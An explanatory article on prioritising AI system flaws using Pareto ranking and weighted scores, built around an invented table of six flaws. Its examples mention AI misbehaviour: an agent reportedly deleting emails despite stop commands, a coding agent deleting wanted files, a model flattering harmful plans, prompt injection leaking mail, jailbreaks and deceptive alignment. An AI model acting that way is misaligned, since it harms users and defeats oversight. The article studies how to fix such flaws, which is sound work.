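# Ranking the flaws of AI systems by severity, exploitability and fix cost: what Pareto methods can and cannot do

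## The ranking problem: six flaws, three criteria and no obvious order

Flaw prioritisation is the practice of deciding which known faults in a system to repair first, which to repair later and which to leave alone. It is routine in software security, where companies learn of more weaknesses in their programs than their engineers have time to fix. Ranking them is hard because a weakness that could do great harm may be very hard to exploit, while one that anybody could exploit may do little harm. The repair may take an afternoon or half a year.

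Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of mathematics that deals with choices like this, where several criteria matter and no option is best on all of them. Its best-known tools are named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. They compare options criterion by criterion, without first adding the criteria together, and pick out the Pareto front, the set of options that no other option matches or beats on every criterion. Security researchers have applied such tools to lists of software weaknesses. It is less clear whether the tools can also rank the failures of AI systems, because those failures are harder to measure and repair, and because developers, users and everyone else affected may disagree about which should come first.

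### More reports than repairs

People usually measure the load on software security by counting CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the numbered catalogue entries for publicly known software vulnerabilities. The security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 of them for 2026 by 13 November, about twice the total for all of 2025 (Cornelißen, *100.000 CVEs*, 2026). VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of the entries to people searching code with AI tools.

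No single company runs all of that software, so any one team faces fewer vulnerabilities than that figure. But even institutions that only have to describe vulnerabilities, not fix them, have fallen behind. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, used to aim to analyse every CVE in its National Vulnerability Database. In 2025 it analysed nearly 42,000, which was 45% more than in any earlier year but still not enough to keep up. Since April 2026 it has promptly analysed only entries that meet certain criteria, and it labels the rest "lowest priority". Companies report the same problem. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 600 cybersecurity professionals in which 67% felt they did not have time to mitigate every vulnerability.

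Ranking helps because attackers use only a small part of the list. VulnCheck puts the share at about 1.4%, according to Cornelißen. Microsoft's October 2026 security updates are a more extreme case. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, gives Cisco's count of 1,415 advisories, of which 85 were rated critical and one had already been exploited. A team that could identify such entries in advance could safely postpone nearly everything else. It has less time to do so than before, since the median gap between a vulnerability's publication and first exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

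For AI systems there is no comparable count. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, added 148 incidents between the start of May and the end of July 2026, according to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026). That is a weak proxy for flaw reports. Many of the 148 are scams in which a criminal used an image or voice generator that worked as its maker intended, and the count omits flaws that have not yet hurt anyone. Atherton also warns that clusters in the data partly reflect which stories the editors chose to research. Developers hold the reports that would give a better figure, but *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found little evidence that they publish them or share them with competitors, and considers AI flaw reporting "decades behind" its software counterpart. The gap between 148 and 100,222 therefore reflects differences in record-keeping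 more than how often AI systems fail. Even at this modest volume, human review of incident reports is increasingly impractical, according to MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), which uses language models to classify them.

### What counts as a flaw

Here, a flaw is a condition or behaviour of an AI system that allows harm or a breach of its safety or security policy. This follows Longpre and colleagues, who use "flaw" as their broadest term. It includes problems that involve no malice and problems that have not yet done any damage. A vulnerability is, more narrowly, a flaw in software that an attacker can use.

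Jailbreaks and prompt injections are two kinds of attack on language models that come up constantly in this field. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its developer trained it to refuse, such as a request for weapon instructions dressed up as fiction. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that the model then follows against its user's wishes. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. Atherton's list of incidents includes a petition to a Brazilian labour court that reportedly contained hidden text meant to manipulate an AI tool called Galileu.

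A typical software bug produces the same fault whenever the same input is given in the same circumstances. A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may produce a safe answer 99 times and a dangerous one the hundredth time. If a model fails on 1% of attempts, a tester who tries ten times still has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure (0.99^10 ≈ 0.90). If users send a million such requests a day, the same 1% means about ten thousand failures daily. Knowing that a flaw exists is therefore of little use for ranking it without some idea of how often it appears.

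Many AI flaws can also cause harm without an attacker. In February 2026, an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite commands to stop. In another case in the same database, GPT-4o allegedly reinforced a Californian's delusions before a suicide attempt. The procedures that companies adopted from software security are poorly suited to such events. SecurityWeek reported that Google's bug bounty for its AI products excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues. According to the report, Google still wants to hear about them but does not consider a bounty the right format for problems with a model's content.

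Flaws in a model are usually harder to repair than ordinary software bugs. A programmer who finds a bug can often point to the faulty lines, replace them and run a test to confirm the fix. A model's behaviour comes from billions of numerical parameters set by training, and no short list of them corresponds to "flatters users who describe a harmful plan". The developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, or restrict what it may do with its tools, but these measures usually make the failure rarer without removing it. Some flaws are easier to fix. For example, an agent deletes files through ordinary software, which a programmer can change to ask for confirmation first. Longpre and colleagues also point to "universal" flaws that affect many models, so that one developer's repair leaves the others exposed.

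### Three criteria and an invented example

Severity is how much harm the flaw causes if it takes effect. Exploitability is how easily or how often the flaw is triggered, whether by an attacker or in ordinary use. Ordinary use has to be added to the definition for AI, so a flaw that appears in everyday conversation without anyone trying to provoke it counts as highly exploitable. Fix cost is the total burden on a developer of removing or reducing the flaw, including labour, computing, delay and lost usefulness.

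Severity and exploitability are standard criteria in software security. *A Survey on Vulnerability Prioritization* (2025), which reviews 82 papers, lists them first in its classification, followed by context and environment, prediction, and system-level aggregates. It has no separate heading for repair cost. One likely reason is that security teams mostly install patches written by software makers, so they don't pay to write them. The developer of an AI system pays for the whole repair, so cost is hard to leave out of the ranking.

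Suppose a company sells an assistant that can read its customers' email, a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code with little supervision) and a tool that describes images. Its staff have confirmed six flaws in these products. The example and its numbers are invented. Severity and exploitability are scored from 0 to 10, where 10 is the worst, and fix cost is measured in days of work by one engineer (engineer-days).

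**Six flaws of AI systems (invented example)**

| Flaw | What happens | Severity | Exploitability | Fix cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mailbox leak | A prompt injection in an incoming email makes the assistant send private messages to a stranger | 8 | 9 | 60 |
| Biological jailbreak | A carefully built request makes the assistant give dangerous biological help | 10 | 3 | 90 |
| Harmful flattery | The assistant praises and endorses users' harmful plans | 6 | 10 | 40 |
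| File deletion | The coding agent deletes files that the user wanted to keep | 7 | 5 | 20 |
| System prompt disclosure | The assistant reveals the standing instructions that its developer wrote for it | 2 | 9 | 2 |
| Image mislabelling | The image tool gives wrong labels to disability aids such as white canes | 5 | 4 | 25 |

The scores run from 0 to 10, as in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard severity score for software vulnerabilities, but they don't come from a CVSS formula. The last column covers only labour, the part of fix cost that is easiest to quantify. All six repairs would take 237 engineer-days, so a company with fewer to spare has to leave something unfixed, at least for a while.

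Each column gives a different order. The biological jailbreak ranks first by severity, and system prompt disclosure ranks last. Those two swap places when the flaws are ranked by fix cost, lowest first. Harmful flattery ranks first by exploitability because it needs no skill or bad intent, while the biological jailbreak ranks last because few people can make it work. A manager who looked at only one column would have a defensible plan, but it would ignore two other criteria that matter.

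### Dominance and incomparability

Some comparisons do not require anyone to say which column matters more. One flaw dominates another if it is at least as urgent on every criterion and more urgent on at least one. "Urgent" here means having the stronger claim to go first, so higher severity, higher exploitability and lower fix cost all count in a flaw's favour. (A cheap repair is not urgent in the everyday sense, but between two equally harmful and equally exploitable flaws it is sensible to start with the one that takes less work.) In symbols, let flaw *i* have severity *s*ᵢ, exploitability *e*ᵢ and fix cost *c*ᵢ. Then flaw *i* dominates flaw *j* when

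*s*ᵢ ≥ *s*ⱼ, *e*ᵢ ≥ *e*ⱼ and *c*ᵢ ≤ *c*ⱼ,

and at least one of the three inequalities is strict. If neither flaw dominates the other, and they do not have identical numbers, the two are incomparable.

Six flaws make 15 pairs, and dominance determines the order of only one. File deletion dominates image mislabelling because it is more severe (7 against 5), is more exploitable (5 against 4) and takes less work to fix (20 engineer-days against 25). Anyone who accepts the numbers and the three criteria should fix file deletion before image mislabelling, whatever importance they attach to each criterion.

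The other 14 pairs all contain a conflict. The mailbox leak is far more severe than system prompt disclosure and equally exploitable, but it takes 60 engineer-days to fix, compared with two for the disclosure. The mailbox leak is also more severe and more exploitable than image mislabelling, but again takes more engineer-days to fix. The biological jailbreak is incomparable with every other flaw in the table because it is the most severe, at 10, but also the hardest to exploit and the one that takes the most engineer-days to fix.

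Fix cost causes much of the disorder. On severity and exploitability alone, dominance would settle six pairs: the mailbox leak would come before file deletion, system prompt disclosure and image mislabelling; harmful flattery would come before system prompt disclosure and image mislabelling; and file deletion would come before image mislabelling. Adding fix cost undoes all but the last of these. This is partly because the invented numbers tend to make the worst flaws expensive to fix. If serious flaws were cheap to fix, there would be fewer conflicts and a team would hardly need a ranking method.

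Being incomparable is different from being equally urgent. If the mailbox leak and harmful flattery were exactly tied, any small change in favour of one would break the tie. But they are incomparable, and if an engineer finds a way to repair the leak in 55 days instead of 60, they remain so, because the leak is still more severe and the flattery is still more exploitable and quicker to fix. There may still be a right answer about which to fix first, but the three numbers don't determine it without a further judgement about how they trade off.

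There are four main views on what to do with the 14 open pairs. The most cautious is to keep the criteria separate and leave the pairs open, so that whoever is responsible can see the conflicts and choose. Another is to order every pair by combining the criteria into one score, which requires somebody to decide how many engineer-days a point of severity is worth. Instead of comparing flaws, a team can also put each one through a decision tree, a fixed series of questions whose answers lead to an action such as repairing it at once or waiting for the next update. Or the team can work out which set of repairs prevents the most harm within the engineer-days it has, in which case it never has to order many of the 14 pairs.

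## Keeping the criteria apart: Pareto ranking

*Perspectives on risk prioritization of data center vulnerabilities* (Grisci, Kuhn and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest defence in security research of keeping the criteria apart. In this review, researchers from two Brazilian universities and Dell call for software that compares vulnerabilities on several metrics at once and produces a set of rankings, none of which beats another on every metric. The people responsible would then choose among these rankings.

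### The case against a single score

A manager who receives a list sorted by one score can see that one vulnerability comes before another, but not why. It may be more dangerous, or it may sit on a server that somebody rated as important. Grisci and colleagues object that a single score prevents the people who should decide from weighing the trade-offs and makes the decision harder to explain. People in the same company also have different priorities, and one formula can reflect only one set of them.

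Priorities also change. In the review's example, a company normally patches the most dangerous vulnerabilities first, but once it detects an attack, it would rather protect the servers that hold sensitive data. The usual formula then gives the wrong order, so the team has to choose new weights (the numbers that set how much each criterion counts) and run the analysis again. Grisci and colleagues make this complaint about VULCON, an earlier system that selects vulnerabilities to patch using preferences its user enters in advance. With software that kept a range of good rankings, the team could switch between them without a new run.

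This complaint applies to programs like VULCON, which search through many possible selections, but much less to a plain weighted score. Changing the weights for 64,000 vulnerabilities means recalculating one column and sorting it again, which takes a computer seconds. A single score also loses information, which is a better reason to distrust it, although a team can reduce the loss by keeping the original columns next to the total.

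Another objection is that ordinal scores should not be multiplied. Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues (2019), in *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)*, introduced a model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability within 12 months of its publication. They call it "faulty" to measure risk by multiplying this probability by a CVSS severity score, because CVSS scores are ordinal. The scores put vulnerabilities in order, but the distances between them have no fixed meaning. Multiplication treats a score of 8 as exactly twice as bad as a score of 4, though it may not be.

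In the six-flaw example, severity times exploitability gives the mailbox leak 72 points, harmful flattery 60, file deletion 35, the biological jailbreak 30, image mislabelling 20 and system prompt disclosure 18. Suppose the staff decide that a severity of 10 understates what a biological attack could do, and raise it to 100. The order of the flaws by severity stays the same, but the jailbreak now has 300 points and moves from fourth place to first. Such changes don't affect dominance, which depends only on the order within each column. File deletion still dominates image mislabelling, and in the other 14 pairs neither flaw dominates the other.

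That is a strong argument for Pareto methods wherever severity is only a rough grade, but criteria can sometimes be combined. If a company could express severity as a loss in dollars or lives, multiplying it by a probability would give the expected loss. Grisci and colleagues apply the warning too broadly when they cite it against merging risk metrics by mathematical operations in general.

Engineers have had a similar dispute about the risk priority number, which is the product of three ratings from 1 to 10 for a failure's severity, its probability and the likelihood of detecting it in later tests. *An Assessment of RPN Prioritization* (2005) describes the method as easy to apply but technically unsound.

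Jacobs and colleagues suggest considering severity and probability "together, but separately" instead of multiplying them. Vulnerabilities that are high on both come first, and those that are low on both can wait. Staff have to judge the rest with their own systems in mind. Jacobs and colleagues admit that this probably won't satisfy anyone who wants a complete decision procedure. They also give no information on the cost of patching, because it differs from firm to firm.

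### Sorting flaws into tiers

Non-dominated sorting turns comparisons between pairs into a rough ranking of the whole list:

1. Compare each flaw with every other flaw.
2. Put all flaws that no other flaw dominates into tier 1. This tier is the Pareto front.
3. Set tier 1 aside and compare the remaining flaws with each other. Those that none of the others dominates form tier 2.
4. Continue until no flaws remain.

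According to *Pareto Rankings*, a support page from the engineering software maker PTC, the standard SAE ARP 5580 applies Pareto ranking to the ways a product can fail, using severity and probability of occurrence as the two criteria.

In the six-flaw example, image mislabelling is the only flaw that another dominates. The table shows the tiers with all three criteria and then without fix cost.

| Tier | Severity, exploitability and fix cost | Severity and exploitability only |
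|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mailbox leak, biological jailbreak, harmful flattery, file deletion, system prompt disclosure | Mailbox leak, biological jailbreak, harmful flattery |
| 2 | Image mislabelling | File deletion, system prompt disclosure |
| 3 | (none) | Image mislabelling |

If a company uses all three criteria to decide what to fix first, it can rule out only image mislabelling. Tier 1 includes both system prompt disclosure, with a severity of 2, and a jailbreak with a severity of 10. Disclosure is there because it takes two engineer-days to fix, less than any other flaw. A flaw that is quicker to fix than every other always reaches the first tier, however trivial it is. So does a flaw that is more severe than every other, even if hardly anyone could trigger it and the repair would take years.

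A team could exclude trivial flaws with a threshold, for example by ignoring every flaw with a severity below 3. Grisci and colleagues, who discuss thresholds for choosing among rankings, point out that a threshold may eliminate the option that would suit the user best after priorities change. Setting a threshold also requires a judgement about how much severity matters, which the team hoped to avoid by using dominance.

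Leaving out fix cost gives a more informative result, with three flaws in tier 1. But system prompt disclosure, which an engineer could fix in two days, then ranks below flaws that take 40, 60 and 90 engineer-days to fix.

Tiers also impose more order than dominance supports. Only file deletion dominates image mislabelling, which is incomparable with the other four flaws, yet the three-criterion sort places image mislabelling below all five. Once engineers have repaired file deletion and taken it off the list, image mislabelling rises to tier 1, although nothing about it has changed. Because a flaw's tier depends on what else is on the list, a team cannot treat the tier number as a grade of urgency to carry over to another list or compare between companies.

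### How many flaws reach the first tier

Five out of six is a lot, but a short list usually has a large first tier. Jacobovic and Zuk (2021), in *A phase transition for the probability of being a maximum*, give exact formulas for the case where the criteria are independent, so that a flaw's severity provides no clue to its exploitability or fix cost, and where no two flaws have the same value on a criterion. For *n* flaws and three criteria, the expected number in tier 1 comes to

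(*H*² + *H*₂) / 2,

where *H* = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n* and *H*₂ = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*².

The formula can be derived by listing the flaws from most to least severe. If exploitability were the only other criterion, a flaw would be in tier 1 exactly when it was more exploitable than every flaw above it. The chance of this is 1 for the first flaw, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and these chances add up to *H*. With fix cost included, the flaw at position *u* is in tier 1 when no flaw above it beats it on both exploitability and fix cost. Among the top *u* flaws, an average of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*u* are not beaten on both criteria by any of the others. Each of the *u* flaws is equally likely to be one of these, so the chance for the flaw at position *u* is that sum divided by *u*. Adding up these chances for the whole list gives the formula.

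For 1,000 flaws, *H* is about 7.49 and *H*₂ about 1.64, so tier 1 should contain about 29 flaws. For 10,000 flaws, it should contain about 49. Shorter lists shrink much less, with about nine flaws out of 30 in tier 1, and between three and four out of six. Pareto ranking therefore works well for filtering the long lists of flaws in software security, but much less well for an AI developer with a few dozen confirmed flaws.

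Each additional criterion makes tier 1 larger because it gives a flaw another way to avoid being dominated. On a list of 1,000 flaws, the expected number in tier 1 rises from 29 with three criteria to 76 with four, 157 with five and about 400 with seven. Jacobovic and Zuk prove that nearly every item on a very long list ends up in tier 1 if the number of criteria stays clearly above the natural logarithm of the list's length, which is about 6.9 for 1,000 items.

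The assumption of independence is convenient but often wrong. When severe flaws tend to be expensive to fix, as in the six-flaw example, a flaw that does well on one criterion tends to do badly on another. One flaw then rarely beats another on all three criteria, so tier 1 grows. Hwang and Tsai (2010), in *Multivariate records based on dominance*, studied a model of such conflict in which an item's values cannot add up to more than a fixed total, so a high value on one criterion limits the others. For three criteria, their formula puts about 242 of 1,000 items in tier 1, compared with 29 under independence. For 10,000 items, the figures are about 1,190 and 49. Conflict between criteria also helps explain why tier 1 of the six-flaw example has more than the expected three or four members. It is unknown whether the criteria conflict as strongly for real AI flaws.

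Rough scales create a different problem. Suppose staff grade each criterion only as "high" or "low", and half of all flaws get the better grade on each. About one flaw in eight then has the better grade on all three criteria. By the reasoning of Jacobovic and Zuk, a list of 1,000 would have about 125 flaws in tier 1, and their identical grades would give staff no way to tell them apart.

### Flaws, rankings and sets of repairs

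Pareto methods can compare whole rankings and sets of repairs as well as single flaws. A ranking is Pareto-optimal if no other ranking follows every criterion at least as closely and one of them more closely. A set of repairs is Pareto-optimal if no other set does at least as well on every objective, such as harm prevented and money spent, and better on one. The six flaws in the example allow 720 rankings without ties and 64 sets of repairs, including repairing nothing. A result about one of these three kinds of option implies little about the other two.

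Kendall's tau is one measure of how closely a ranking follows a criterion. It takes the number of pairs that two rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number that they put in opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. The result is 1 for identical rankings and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. In the example, the orders by severity and by fix cost agree on only two of the 15 pairs. Both put file deletion before harmful flattery and before image mislabelling. Tau is therefore (2 − 13)/15, or about −0.73.

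The order by severity and the order by fix cost are both Pareto-optimal, because no other ranking follows severity as closely as the first or fix cost as closely as the second. Yet they are almost opposites, since one begins with the biological jailbreak and ends with system prompt disclosure, while the other does the reverse. Dominance excludes the 360 rankings that put image mislabelling above file deletion, because swapping those two flaws would bring any such ranking closer to all three criteria. The other 360 rankings include many that a sensible manager would reject.

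### Ranking 64,409 vulnerabilities

Colombelli, Matter and colleagues (2022), who had all worked on the review, tested the idea in *Multi-objective prioritization for data center vulnerability remediation*. They used a large organisation's list of 64,409 vulnerabilities on 3,583 assets in its data centre. They ranked these by three metrics: risk, a score that reflects both severity and exploitability; age, the time since the vulnerability was discovered in the data centre; and the importance of the affected application. Many entries had identical values, which left only 6,419 distinct ones to rank.

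An evolutionary algorithm searched for good rankings. It started with a population of 250 rankings, recombined and altered them partly at random, kept the better ones, and repeated the process for 300 generations. A ranking's fitness on a metric is its Kendall's tau with a list sorted by that metric. Each metric has two such lists, because the other two metrics can break ties in either order, and the fitness calculation uses the list closer to the ranking.

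The starting population contained the six perfect lists, ten random rankings and a series of rankings made with the Borda count. This method adds up an item's positions in several lists, with or without weights, and puts the lowest total first. In the six-flaw example, equal weights give nine points each to the mailbox leak, harmful flattery, file deletion and system prompt disclosure, and 13 each to image mislabelling and the biological jailbreak. The biological jailbreak therefore comes joint last, although it is the most dangerous flaw. The study used Borda rankings only as starting points for the search to improve on.

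Colombelli and colleagues compared two algorithms, NSGA-II and AGE-MOEA. NSGA-II uses non-dominated sorting to put the rankings in each generation into tiers. When it can keep only part of a tier, it keeps the rankings that differ most from their neighbours, to keep the front varied. AGE-MOEA also sorts the rankings into tiers, but it estimates the shape of the front and uses this estimate to score how good and how distinctive each ranking is. AGE-MOEA produced the better front with the prepared starting population.

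The user enters a weight between 0 and 1 for each metric only after this search. The program uses the weights to select several rankings from the front, then looks for the one that reaches the organisation's targets with the fewest patches. In the experiments, a target was a given percentage cut in the mean of all three metrics. The table compares AGE-MOEA, averaged over 15 runs, with whichever of the six perfect lists needed the fewest patches.

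| Cut in the mean of every metric | Patches with the best perfect list | Patches with AGE-MOEA | Saving |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 27,840 | 2,067 | 93% |
| 5% | 48,170 | 14,995 | 69% |
| 10% | 64,340 | 32,874 | 49% |
| 15% | 64,350 | 46,604 | 28% |
| 30% | 64,350 | 62,449 | 3% |

Colombelli and colleagues report an average saving of 48.17%, which is the mean of the five savings in the last column. The average depends heavily on the choice of targets. Without the 1% target it would be 37%, and an organisation that wanted a 30% cut would save almost nothing.

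The measure also exaggerates the contrast between the methods, because the program removes each patched vulnerability and recalculates the mean for those that are left. This is why even a perfect list needs 64,340 of 64,409 patches to lower the means by 10%. Patching a random half of the list would remove about half of the danger, but the mean would hardly move. A random order needed about 59,018 patches to lower the means by 1%. Patching a vulnerability that is newer than average even worsens the result, because it raises the mean age of the rest. If the target had been to cut the total of every metric by 5%, a random order would have met it after roughly 3,200 patches, and the gap between the methods would probably have been much smaller.

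The choice of competitors also limits what the results show. Each perfect list follows one metric and uses the other two only to break ties, so it predictably does badly on a target that involves all three. The study does not include the obvious rival, an optimiser that minimises a single weighted sum of the three metrics. It also does not report how many patches the Borda rankings would have needed, although the team had already made those rankings. The special starting population, which contained many Borda rankings, reduced AGE-MOEA's patches for the 5% target from 17,815 to 14,995 but did not help NSGA-II on that target. The results are good evidence that a team with targets for three metrics should take all three into account, but they do not show that keeping the metrics apart works better than adding them up.

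The study's three metrics also differ from the criteria in the six-flaw problem. It left out fix cost, so a patch that takes ten minutes counts the same as one that takes a week. Colombelli and colleagues acknowledge that working hours are an important metric, but doubt that experts could estimate them for millions of vulnerabilities. An AI developer with 30 flaws would not have that problem. The study also combines severity and exploitability into a single risk score, even though it cites with approval Jacobs and colleagues' warning to keep the two separate.

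### Choosing the weights afterwards

The method postpones the user's choice of weights until the last step but doesn't eliminate it. Grisci and colleagues describe two ways to use a finished set of rankings. If users can state their preferences once the situation is clear, software can apply these as weights to the stored rankings. If they can't, they can look at the options and pick one, which reveals their preferences without anyone writing them down. According to the review, people usually find it hard to define their preferences explicitly, so systems more often let them choose directly.

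Choosing the weights after the search lets a manager try several sets and see what each would mean, such as how many more patches the company would need if it gave more weight to important applications. This is easier than deciding in the abstract that importance deserves a weight of 0.6. The company also doesn't have to repeat the search whenever its priorities change, which matters when the search involves thousands of positions and hundreds of generations.

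Direct choice, however, works only with a small set of options. Nobody can compare 250 rankings with 64,409 entries each, so the data-centre program needs weights to narrow them down. *Multi-criteria Anomaly Detection using Pareto Depth Analysis* (2011) proves that some members of a front may not come first under any weights, so this step can rule out some of the rankings the search found. A manager can choose directly from a table of six flaws, but producing that table doesn't require an evolutionary algorithm.

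### No Pareto ranking of AI flaws so far

No published study appears to have sorted the flaws of AI systems by Pareto rank. The closest match in terms of data is *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025), which models how supervisors handle reports of AI risks. Each report has an accessibility, a potential damage and a supervision cost, which largely correspond to exploitability, severity and fix cost. But a report's priority is log(1 + accessibility × damage). The formula merges two of the criteria and leaves out the cost. (The model also uses a Pareto distribution, in which a few reports account for most of the damage. That is a different idea named after the same economist.)

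Other work on AI systems also reduces several criteria to one number. *CART* (2026), a method for automatically probing language models for failures, computes a weighted score from severity, the extent of the damage, reproducibility and the evaluator's confidence, then assigns one of four priority levels. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) uses weighted aggregation based partly on how often attacks succeed. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) calculates a CVSS base score for each path an attacker could take through a medical system that contains a language model.

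None of these scores includes the cost of a repair. The same gap exists in rankings of broad risks. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts but did not ask how feasible or effective countermeasures would be. According to the paper, its priorities therefore reflect perceived danger and not a cost-benefit analysis.

AI researchers use Pareto methods to compare designs. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2025) looks for combinations of safety instructions and content filters that offer the best trade-offs between blocking malware requests, blocking jailbreaks, handling harmless requests well and answering quickly. *MoMHa* (2026) optimises the software around a language model for accuracy, safety and the amount of text the model has to process. Both help a developer choose how to build or protect a system, but not which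 of its known flaws to work on.

The mathematics would be easy to transfer. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends failure mode, effects and criticality analysis for AI, and SAE ARP 5580 prescribes Pareto tiers for this kind of analysis. One of the paper's examples is deceptive alignment, in which a model learns to trick its human reviewers during training and later pursues harmful goals of its own. The paper rates the severity "catastrophic" and the probability low but not zero. If nothing else on the list was as severe, non-dominated sorting would put this failure in tier 1 whether its probability was one in ten or one in a million.

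## Combining the criteria in one score

A developer with one free engineer can start only one repair. Five of the six flaws share the first Pareto tier, so the tiers don't determine which one to repair first, but a single score would. Combining several criteria into one number is called scalarisation. The simplest method is a weighted sum, which multiplies each criterion by a weight and adds the results.

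### The case for one number

A single number is easy to communicate. A customer or a regulator can compare a 9 with a 4 without knowing how either system works. Anthropic, which has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks, hopes such a scale would let developers and governments discuss the risks "in consistent terms". Software can also use the number to sort thousands of flaws overnight, or to block the release of any product with a flaw above 9.

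A published formula also lets outsiders check the result. Each CVSS score comes with a vector, a short string of codes that records the inputs. Anyone who disputes the score can recalculate it and point to the input they think is wrong. That answers much of Grisci and colleagues' complaint that a manager can't see why one entry ranks above another.

The most ambitious argument for a single score is that a team can't avoid scoring and can only choose whether to state its weights. A team has to repair flaws in some order, and any strict order of a finite list can be written as a score by giving the last flaw one point, the next-to-last two, and so on. Suppose the staff in the six-flaw example discuss each case without a formula and fix the mailbox leak before harmful flattery. They have accepted 20 more engineer-days and slightly lower exploitability in return for two more points of severity.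 On this view, they have weighted severity against the other two criteria, but nobody wrote the weights down, so nobody can question them or apply them to the next decision.

The argument is slightly overstated. Any ranking can be expressed as a score, but some sensible rankings cannot be produced by a weighted sum of the criteria, whatever the weights. The choice is still between stated and unstated rules, which is a good reason to state them.

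### Weighting the six flaws

A team has to reverse the fix cost scale before adding it to the other criteria, so that a higher score means an easier fix. Here, ease of fixing is 10 minus a tenth of the engineer-days needed. The mailbox leak then scores 4, the biological jailbreak 1, harmful flattery 6, file deletion 8, system prompt disclosure 9.8 and image mislabelling 7.5. The table shows the weighted sums for five sets of weights, each given in the order severity, exploitability and ease of fixing.

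| Flaw | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mailbox leak | 7.00 | 7.90 | 7.70 | 6.00 | 6.80 |
| Biological jailbreak | 4.67 | 7.00 | 8.40 | 5.50 | 3.60 |
| Harmful flattery | 7.33 | 7.20 | 6.40 | 6.00 | 7.60 |
| File deletion | 6.67 | 6.50 | 6.90 | 7.50 | 6.60 |
| System prompt disclosure | 6.93 | 4.88 | 3.48 | 5.90 | 7.92 |
| Image mislabelling | 5.50 | 4.95 | 5.15 | 6.25 | 5.60 |

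A different flaw comes first in each of the five columns, and these five flaws make up the whole Pareto front. Image mislabelling cannot come first under any weights, because file deletion beats it on every criterion.

Equal weights put system prompt disclosure only 0.07 points behind a leak of private email. This is odd, because Anthropic publishes its models' system prompts and does not try to stop the models from revealing them. It happens because ten engineer-days count as only one point on the fix-cost scale. Under equal weights, a flaw that is one point more severe can therefore take ten days longer to fix and still get the same score. Under the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it can take 60 days longer.

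The exchange rate also depends on how the team converts engineer-days into a score. If the score were 10 minus a twentieth of the engineer-days, equal weights would make one point of severity equivalent to 20 days, and the mailbox leak would tie with harmful flattery at 8.00. A team would do better to argue about days per point than about weights, because a manager can judge whether 60 days is too much for one point of severity but has no comparable feel for a weight of 0.6.

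If every combination of weights were equally likely, system prompt disclosure, the most trivial flaw on the list, would come first in 33% of cases, followed by harmful flattery in 26%, the mailbox leak in 18%, file deletion in 14% and the biological jailbreak in 9%. Casually chosen weights can therefore put a trivial flaw first, but a team doesn't need exact weights to avoid this. Harmful flattery scores four points higher than system prompt disclosure on severity and one point higher on exploitability, but 3.8 points lower on cheapness. Anyone who gives severity at least as much weight as cheapness will therefore rank harmful flattery above the disclosure. Putting the biological jailbreak first requires a much heavier weight on severity, more than about 69% if exploitability and cheapness share the rest equally.

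### Options that no weights select

Each member of the front came first under some weights, but this depends on the numbers in the example. Another example has three flaws, rated only for severity and exploitability. A dormant flaw (10, 0) would be catastrophic, but nobody can trigger it. A harmless flaw (0, 10) appears constantly. A moderate flaw (4, 4) does some damage and takes some effort to trigger. None of them dominates another.

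If severity has the weight *w* and exploitability has 1 − *w*, the dormant flaw gets 10*w* points, the harmless flaw 10(1 − *w*) and the moderate flaw 4. At least one of the two weights is always 0.5 or more, so either the dormant or the harmless flaw gets at least 5 points, and the moderate flaw cannot rank first under any weights.

Yet the moderate flaw is the only one that causes any harm. A weighted sum lets a high value on one criterion make up for a zero on another, but harm requires both a bad consequence and a way to bring it about. Multiplying the two ratings would give 0, 0 and 16, which ranks the flaws correctly here, although Jacobs and colleagues' warning about multiplying rough grades still applies. A manager who puts the moderate flaw first is reasonable and is not using hidden weights.

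Another kind of score, named after the Russian mathematician Pafnuty Chebyshev, does select it. The method starts from an ideal point with the top value on every criterion, here (10, 10). For each flaw, it multiplies the shortfall on each criterion by that criterion's weight and keeps only the largest result:

score = max over all criteria *k* of *w*ₖ × (idealₖ − valueₖ).

The lowest score comes first. With weights of 0.5, the dormant and harmless flaws each score 0.5 × 10 = 5, while the moderate flaw scores 0.5 × 6 = 3.

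Every flaw on a Pareto front ranks first under some set of Chebyshev weights if the ideal is set slightly above the best real values, so that no shortfall is zero. Dividing 1 by the flaw's shortfall on each criterion gives such weights, because all its weighted shortfalls then equal 1. Another flaw could score 1 or less only by matching or beating it on every criterion, and only a flaw with identical values can do that.

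The next table applies the method to the six flaws, with an ideal of 10 on each criterion. It omits the weights, which are equal and so don't affect the order.

| Flaw | Severity shortfall | Exploitability shortfall | Cheapness shortfall | Largest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful flattery | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| File deletion | 3 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Mailbox leak | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Image mislabelling | 5 | 6 | 2.5 | 6 |
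| System prompt disclosure | 8 | 1 | 0.2 | 8 |
| Biological jailbreak | 0 | 7 | 9 | 9 |

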